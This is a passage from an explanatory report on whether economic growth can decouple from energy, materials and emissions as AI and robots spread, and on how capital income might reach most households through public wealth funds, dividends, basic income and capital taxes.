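Another part comes from statisticians counting coal power by the heat in the coal and solar power by the electricity it delivers. If a coal plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, replacing it with solar panels cuts measured energy use by 60%, although customers get the same electricity. This is a real gain, since nobody has to dig up and burn the coal, but a country can make it only once.

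Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) searched 11,609 references and reviewed 835 articles for *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*. Relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon dioxide, but not for useful exergy, the energy that does work such as turning a wheel or heating a room. Output has separated from primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, mostly to the extent that people got better at turning that energy into useful work. The review found few examples of long-term absolute decoupling of any kind. It covers studies up to June 2019, so it misses later growth in solar power and electric cars.

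Replacing engines with electric motors could provide large energy savings for decades, because motors waste much less energy. The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* measures useful energy in detail for the first time, according to Evans (2026) of the climate news site Carbon Brief. It projects that cooling alone will account for 40% of the rise in useful energy over the next decade.

### Carbon dioxide

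Emissions can fall even when energy use doesn't. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel and cement emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the range as a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the decline comes from the war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made oil scarce. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the Norwegian institute CICERO, warns that one year's drop isn't a peak unless structural change drives it.

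The longer trend is better evidence. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. If world output grew about 3% a year, emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.6% a year, twice as fast as energy intensity. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now prevent around two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Total emissions will still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, because of peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia.

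Emissions are falling in dozens of countries, including some with growing economies. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, analysed 113 countries and called decoupling "the norm, not the exception" (Euronews, 2025). But it also counts countries as decoupling if their emissions are rising more slowly than output.

The strongest evidence of absolute decoupling comes from two critics of growth, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel. In 2023 they identified 11 rich countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, where emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while output grew. They counted emissions behind imports, so moving factories abroad can't explain the result. But at the pace of those years, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%, equivalent to a fall of about 1.4% a year. Making the same cut in 25 years would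 require a fall of 11% a year.

Vogel and Hickel conclude that the rich countries they studied haven't achieved green growth. Their test divides the carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming equally among the world's people and assumes that countries never speed up their emissions cuts. The remaining budget is now about 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions, so almost any rich country would fail. Their figures give good reason to doubt that rich countries are cutting emissions fast enough, but they also show that output can grow while emissions fall.

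### What robots do to energy use

Industrial robots themselves use little electricity. About 4.7 million were working in factories in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. If each drew an average of 2 kilowatts all year, they would use about 80 billion kilowatt-hours, around 0.3% of the world's electricity.

Robots' effect on the rest of the factory matters more than their own energy use. In a 2022 study of manufacturing in 38 countries, Wang, Lee and Li found that industries with more robots used less energy per unit of output. This could be because robots waste less material and make fewer faulty parts, or because a busier factory spreads its heating and lighting over more products. But total energy use can still rise if the factories make more goods.

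Industry's energy intensity has improved more slowly since 2019, although the number of robots has grown by about 70%. Heavy industries such as steel and cement, where robots do little of the energy-intensive work, probably account for most of this trend.

### What AI might save

AI can also run existing equipment more efficiently. In one measured case, Google's subsidiary DeepMind reported in 2016 that software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Most larger figures are estimates of what might happen.

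According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, the energy that reaches its users. In heavy industry, AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. The IEA's 2025 report on AI estimated that AI could save about 300 TWh of electricity in buildings, and that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines. The freed capacity would delay the need for new lines, which mainly saves metal and land rather than energy.

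All these savings depend on firms and governments removing barriers. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest obstacle, and companies often can't get the data the software needs.

### What AI uses

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, 17% more, while the world's electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). They therefore accounted for about 8% of that year's growth in demand.

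Earlier this year, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, puts the figure at about 1,000 TWh. Shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections make much faster growth unlikely before 2030, but the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after that.

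Data centres cluster, so their share of electricity use can be much higher in some countries than worldwide. They used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected 6.7 to 12% by 2028. In Ireland they used 22% in 2024. By 2030 gas will probably supply around 60% of data centres' power in the United States, coal nearly half in China and renewables around 70% in the European Union. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use, because power is becoming cleaner.

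The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. The IEA calculates that using AI for every ordinary web search would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

Electricity use in AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, these centres did the equivalent of at least 15 times as many tasks as a year earlier. The number of active users roughly tripled, so the computing work per user rose about fivefold. Part of this increase came from training new models and part from new uses. Generating a video, or running an agent on a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

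### Water, chips and minerals

Data centres need water for cooling, and so do most of the power stations that supply them. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that data centres use about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to produce their electricity and chips, and that this could reach 1,200 billion by 2030. Even the higher figure would be well under 0.1% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide, though the demand can be a serious burden in a dry area. Google estimated that a median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, but that figure leaves out the water used by power stations.

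The IEA also estimated that by 2030 data centres will need about 2% of the world's present copper supply but more than a tenth of its gallium, a metal used in power electronics that comes almost entirely from China. The scarcest item at the moment is the fast memory used in AI chips, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Discarded servers might produce 1 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste over the 2020s, according to a 2024 estimate in *Nature Computational Science*, compared with 62 million tonnes of all kinds in 2022 alone.

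### Does AI save more energy than it uses?

AI could also raise energy use by making people richer. The IEA estimates that the extra output could add 1 to 4% to the world's energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people adopt AI. Energy demand would grow by a smaller percentage than output because most of the extra output would come from office services and rich countries, where a dollar of output takes less energy.

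The table compares the three effects. It converts the IEA's percentages to exajoules using the world total implied by the IEA's savings estimate, about 433 exajoules.

| Effect on world energy use | Exajoules a year |
|---|---|
| Savings from AI in 2035, if the obstacles disappear | −13 |
| Electricity for all data centres in 2030 | +3.4 |
| Energy for the extra output from AI in 2035 | +4 to +17 |
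| Sum | −5 to +8 |

This estimate is rough, because the data-centre figure includes many computers that don't run AI, and data centres' energy use will keep growing after 2030. Still, it shows that AI could lower or raise the world's energy use by 1 or 2%, and that the energy needed to produce extra output probably matters more than the energy data centres use.

Data centres' electricity use will rise by about 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, equal to 0.4% of the world's final energy consumption. If AI raises world output by 0.4% over those years, the extra electricity won't raise energy use per unit of output. AI will probably meet that threshold, since Acemoglu's forecast, one of the lowest, is that it will raise US output by 1 to 1.5% over ten years. But meeting it doesn't reduce total energy use, which must fall if the resource base is fixed.

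### How much of the savings people lose to rebound

Estimates of savings from efficiency usually assume that people go on using their machines as before. Economists measure rebound as the percentage of the expected saving that doesn't happen. If better insulation should save a household 100 units of heat but the family turns up the thermostat and saves only 80, the rebound is 20%.

Rebound is moderate for a single use of energy. In 2009, Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed studies of car travel and household heating and cooling in rich countries, and concluded that rebound typically cancels less than 30% of the energy savings. In 2016, Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner estimated the total at 20 to 40%, including the energy used by what people buy with the money they save.

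Economy-wide rebound seems to be larger. Paul Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings, since cheaper energy services also change prices and raise output. This evidence is weaker than that on households, because most of it comes from models and nobody can compare an economy with an identical one that didn't become more efficient.

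Over very long periods, rebound can exceed 100%. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that lighting in Britain became about 1,000 times more efficient between 1800 and 2000, while light use per person rose about 6,500-fold. Energy use for lighting therefore rose more than sixfold per person. Incomes also rose 15-fold, so efficiency wasn't the only cause. AI computing resembles lighting in the nineteenth century more than home heating today, because people are still finding new uses for it.

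If 30% of AI's potential savings disappears in this way, the 13 exajoules in the table shrink to about 9, and the sum runs from a small saving of about 1 exajoule to an increase of 12. (Subtracting the full economy-wide rebound would count the extra output twice.)

The historical 1.3% yearly fall in energy intensity already includes the effect of rebound, but engineering plans must allow for it. If rebound cancels half of every efficiency gain, equipment has to become about 4% more efficient each year to cut energy per unit of output by 2%.

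### What this means for growth of 2 to 3% a year

Total resource use stays flat only if use per unit of output falls by about 2% a year when output grows 2%, and by 2.9% a year when it grows 3%. The table applies past global rates of improvement to both cases.

| Resource, with its past yearly fall per unit of output | Change in use, output growing 2% a year | Change in use, output growing 3% a year | Use after 30 years of 3% growth |
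|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, 0.3% (1970–2017) | +1.7% | +2.7% | 2.2 times |
| Energy, 1.3% (since 2019) | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.6 times |
| Energy, 2% (2010–2019) | none | +0.9% | 1.3 times |
| Carbon dioxide, 2.6% (past decade) | −0.7% | +0.3% | 1.1 times |

At 2% economic growth, the world could hold its energy use steady by matching the energy intensity gains of the 2010s, and emissions would fall slowly. At 3% growth, no resource in the table shows absolute decoupling. In 2023 governments agreed to aim for energy intensity gains of about 4% a year by 2030. At that rate energy use would fall by about 1% a year even with 3% growth, but the world has never sustained gains that fast.

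Materials are much further from that point. To keep extraction flat while the economy grows 2% a year, output per tonne would have to rise at least six times as fast as it has since 1970. Recycling, longer-lasting buildings and the end of large building programmes in Asia could help, but the world as a whole has not yet tried anything on the necessary scale.

If automation speeds up growth, keeping energy use flat becomes harder. With growth of 5% a year, the top of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 4.8% a year, more than twice as fast as in the 2010s. Much of the extra output might come from software and services, but an economy that builds large numbers of robots, data centres and power stations will first need a lot of steel, copper and concrete.

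## Whether capital income can reach most households

Even if energy and materials allow output to keep growing, a smaller share of it may go to wages. If capital's share of income rises, most people will not gain much unless they own capital or a government that owns or taxes capital pays them part of the income.

### Who owns capital now

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, estimates every quarter how household wealth, meaning what households own minus their debts, is distributed. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, it divides the national total for each kind of asset and debt among households using a survey it runs every three years. The table gives shares for the first half of 2026, from Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) and *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) in FRED, the database of the Federal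 Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of company shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 36% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The accounts' figures add up to 69% of all wealth for the richest tenth, though Barr cited the same accounts in July and gave 59%. The richest tenth also own about 87% of shares in listed and private corporations, which the Federal Reserve counts together.

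Share ownership has become more concentrated since the turn of the century. The 40% of households just below the richest tenth owned 21.2% of company shares in 2002, according to FRED, almost twice what they own now.

The value of American households' shares, including those in pension accounts, rose by \$10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). If households owned all these shares in the proportions in the table, those in the richest tenth gained an average of about \$700,000 each and those in the poorer half about \$1,800.

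The true gap is somewhat smaller because pensions spread ownership more widely. In 2025, 19% of American families owned shares directly, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). Trammell and Patel report that 58% owned some in 2022, including shares held through pensions and funds. But pension accounts are unequal as well. FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) shows that households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth hold 10.6% of the money in these accounts. That is about 12 times their share of the population.

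So far, shareholders' growing wealth hasn't made incomes much more unequal. In the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), real median family income rose by 7% between the two surveys, while mean income fell by 6% because incomes at the top declined. A rise in share prices adds to wealth at once but counts as income only when owners sell.

Other countries have the same pattern in milder form. In the euro area, the richest tenth holds about 57% of wealth and the poorer half about 5%, according to the European Central Bank's accounts. The World Inequality Lab estimates these shares at 75% and 2% for the world.

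Some of the poorer half are young people who will save later. Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest in America, and the youngest families lost wealth between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). But young people save mainly out of wages. Trammell and Patel argue that if wages stop mattering, children's wealth will depend almost entirely on what their parents own and choose to pass on. A family that spent its wealth could then hardly ever rebuild it.

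### Why a home is a poor claim on automation

Much of the poorer half's wealth is in homes, which save their owners rent but don't become more productive when machines do. Better software can make an existing robot do more work, but it doesn't increase the amount of housing a home provides.

Trammell and Patel add that the price of a house comes mostly from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people. Land alone is often cheap, and the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Houses near workplaces may lose value if fewer people need to live there. This part of their argument is more speculative, since people also pay to live near friends and good schools, and may pay more for that as they get richer.

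Mortgages make homes riskier. Suppose a family has a \$300,000 house and owes \$240,000 on it, so its wealth is \$60,000. If the price falls by 10%, the family loses half of that wealth. The share of American wealth held by the poorer half of the population fell below 1% after the housing crash, as Beren notes, and has only partly recovered. The family also repays the loan out of wages, so a worker whose job disappears may lose the house too.

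### Giving people shares

One remedy is to give everyone some capital of their own, which economists call universal basic capital. The US already has a small version. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts \$1,000 into an account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, invested in a fund that tracks American shares. If it earns 5% a year after inflation, the account will hold about \$2,400 when the child turns 18 and yield \$120 a year.

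At a return of 20%, which full automation might bring, the account would hold \$26,600 and yield \$5,300 a year. Such accounts would therefore return the most when people need them most. But they would not help a worker who loses a job next year, because the returns take time to build up, as Imas told Patel.

Imas's main worry is which assets to buy. The winner might be a robotics company that is still private, in which case a fund that tracks listed shares would miss most of the gain. But Imas thinks people who own shares are safer than people who live on government payments, because a new government can cancel a payment more easily than it can confiscate property.

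Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could raise small savers' returns by letting banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, or by taxing private companies more heavily than listed ones so that more companies sell shares to the public. They also think governments might have to stop poorer people from selling their capital and spending the proceeds, because nobody could earn it back from wages.

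### Public wealth funds

A government can instead own capital and pay everyone an equal dividend, including people who own no capital themselves. Because the government holds the stake, households cannot sell it by mistake.

In the earlier example, the poorer half of the population earned 25% of labour income and 2.5% of capital income. When the capital share was 80%, they received 7% of all income. (The example is slightly generous, since the poorer half own only 1.1% of company shares.) Let $\alpha$ be the capital share and $f$ the fraction of all capital that the fund owns. If the fund pays out its whole income equally, the poorer half's share of income is

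$$0.25\,(1-\alpha) + 0.025\,\alpha\,(1-f) + 0.5\,\alpha f$$

If the capital share is 80% and a fund owns a third of all capital, the terms are 5%, 1.3% and 13.3%, which add up to about 20%.

| Capital share | Poorer half's share of income, no fund | With a fund owning a third of capital | Fund needed to keep their share at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 22% | none |
| 60% | 11.5% | 21% | 16% of capital |
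| 80% | 7% | 20% | 24% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 18% | 28% |

These figures assume that the fund never reinvests, but its share of capital then shrinks if private owners reinvest. If capital earns 8% a year and the capital stock grows by 3%, the fund has to reinvest three eighths of its income to keep its one-third share, and the poorer half receive about 15% of total income instead of 20%. If capital earns 30% and the stock grows by 25%, the fund can pay out only a sixth of its income, and the poorer half receive about 9% of total income, though output would be growing far faster.

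Norway has the largest public fund. The government has invested its oil and gas revenue since 1996, and the fund is now worth about \$2 trillion, roughly four times the country's yearly output. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Politicians aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. If they paid that out equally, each Norwegian would get about \$10,000 a year, but they use it to pay for public services.

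If the American capital stock is worth three years of output, a fund would need assets worth about one year's output, or \$30 trillion, to own a third of it. Norway has saved more than that relative to its economy, but it had oil. Most governments would have to raise the money through taxes.

Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, proposed a way to spread capital income to most households in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value. If every company paid the levy and a fund kept all the shares, the fund would own a third of all company shares after 16 years. When shares return 5% a year, the levy would take half of shareholders' income from them.

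OpenAI's 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Its rival Anthropic had included national funds with stakes in AI in a list of policy options in October 2025. Both companies have a financial interest in such funds, because a fund that buys shares in AI companies helps to push up their price.

The main objection is that such a fund concentrates power. A government that owned a third of every domestic company could decide who runs them. Norway limits the problem by investing only abroad and owning at most a tenth of any listed company. Trammell and Patel argue that if large investors earn higher returns, the efficient way to share income equally is for the state to own all capital, and that the main reason not to do so is to keep power spread widely.

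### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best test of an equal dividend. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid almost every resident an annual dividend since 1982, usually \$1,000 to \$2,000 in recent years.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) studied whether Alaska's yearly dividend to residents made people stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had matched its employment before the payments began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu think some people worked less, but that residents' extra spending created enough local jobs to make up for it. The payment is too small to live on, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a dividend large enough to replace wages.

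Alaska's experience also supports the worry about politicians. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. Since then, the size of the dividend has depended on a yearly political fight.

### A thousand dollars a month

Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested a larger payment in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive \$1,000 a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 who received \$50 a month. Altman helped fund the trial.

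The larger payment lowered the share of recipients in work by about 2 percentage points and their working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients earned about \$1,500 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments, and leisure grew more than any other recorded use of their time. Recipients didn't find better jobs. The income effect is therefore modest, and most of the money still made households richer.

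Household spending rose by about \$300 a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. Some of the remaining cash replaced lost earnings, and surveys tend to miss part of what people spend. Recipients also took on more debt, and their net worth did not clearly improve, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes cash will turn people into owners of capital.

People knew the payments would end after three years, so they had a reason to keep their jobs. A permanent income might reduce work more. But lost hours reduce output less as automation advances. If everyone worked 4% less, output would fall by about 2.4% when labour earns 60% of income, and by 0.8% when it earns 20%.

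Paying \$1,000 a month to all 270 million American adults would cost \$3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. A negative income tax, which shrinks the payment as earnings rise, would cost less. The payment might be \$12,000 a year for someone with no earnings and fall by 40 cents for each dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of \$30,000. But low-paid workers would then keep only 60 cents of each extra dollar, before other taxes. Imas told Patel that a negative income tax works as insurance from the day it becomes law, but that a later government could abolish it just when people can no longer find work.

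### Public ownership of compute

If output comes to depend on compute, as in Restrepo's model, governments could own compute instead of shares. They could rent it out and distribute the income, or give each person an allowance to use or sell. Altman suggested the second idea in 2024 under the name "universal basic compute". Existing public projects are far more limited. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and a US government pilot gives researchers access to computing power, but neither is meant to provide people with an income.

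The main objection is that chips are a bad long-term asset. By Albrecht's figures, AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year and have to earn 33% to attract savers. Of every \$33 in rent, the government would need \$30 to replace worn-out and obsolete chips, leaving \$3 to pay out. Owning compute also means betting that the profits go to data centres rather than to the companies that make chips, models or electricity. A fund with shares in all of them avoids that bet. Public compute may still be useful for giving researchers and small firms access, which is a different aim.

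### When wages no longer pay for government

Governments rely heavily on taxing work. Payroll taxes alone bring in about a third of US federal revenue, and wages also provide most of the base for income tax. A government that takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income collects 24% of output when wages make up 60% of output. If wages fall to 20% of output, it collects only 18%, and it has to raise the tax on capital income to 22.5% to get back to 24%. Fast growth would help, since 18% of an economy that has grown by more than a third is more money than before, but more people would also need support.

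In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers. These taxes reduce the reward for working, but that matters less when people do less of the work. Later, AI systems might run much of the economy themselves and use most of its output to expand. People's consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking too much early leaves less to grow. How much to tax depends on how much people value the present over the future.

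Some proposals would tax AI sooner. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund that AI companies would pay into, for training workers and building infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that companies might pay the government 3% of their revenue from each use of a model. On revenue of \$100 billion, that levy would raise \$3 billion, or about \$9 per American. According to public finance theory, such levies are also inefficient when the customer is another business, because they make firms avoid a machine even where it is the cheaper way to produce.

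### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. They think full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to preserve people's incentive to work. But they admit that the tax would do more damage than it would today. When machines can build machines, growth depends on how much people invest, so a tax that discourages saving slows growth permanently.

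An example shows how much taxing capital income might slow growth. Suppose machines produce everything, capital earns 20% a year after wear and tear, and owners reinvest three quarters of what they receive. The economy grows 15% a year. If the government takes 40% of capital income and divides it equally among everyone, and people spend all of these payments, growth falls to 9% a year. After ten years, output is 2.4 times its starting level instead of 4 times. But the poorer half receive 21.5% of income instead of 2.5%, so their income is then five times what it would have been without the tax. The tax would leave them worse off only after about 40 years.

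If the government invested the revenue in a wealth fund instead of paying it all out, growth would not have to slow, but the poorer half would wait longer for their money.

A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whether they spent now or later. Trammell and Patel accept this, but consider the tax an incomplete answer because the biggest fortunes would keep growing faster than the rest. In conversation with Patel, Trammell suggested using such a tax to buy shares for everyone, which would be safer than seizing part of one famous company. Patel worries that even a low wealth tax would rise over time, as income tax did. The top income tax rate, federal and state combined, is now about 50% in some American states.

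Large inheritances may be a better target for taxes. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances reduces saving by less than taxing the living does. Governments could use the revenue to top up small inheritances.

Taxing land has neither drawback, because nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it. But only about 5% of income comes from natural resources. Even if a government taxed away all of that income and shared it equally, the poorer half's share of income would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points, from 7% to 9.5% in the example with an 80% capital share.

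Capital flight is the most serious obstacle. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much after about eight years, but if capital earns 100%, this takes less than a year. Factories that need no skilled workers could also go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel warn that a tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

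In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from its main parts. A worldwide tax on wealth would be much harder to agree on, and sharing the revenue with poor countries harder still. A country can, however, set up its own wealth fund without a treaty. Norway receives income from companies all over the world because it bought their shares, but a country without oil would first have to find the money to buy them.
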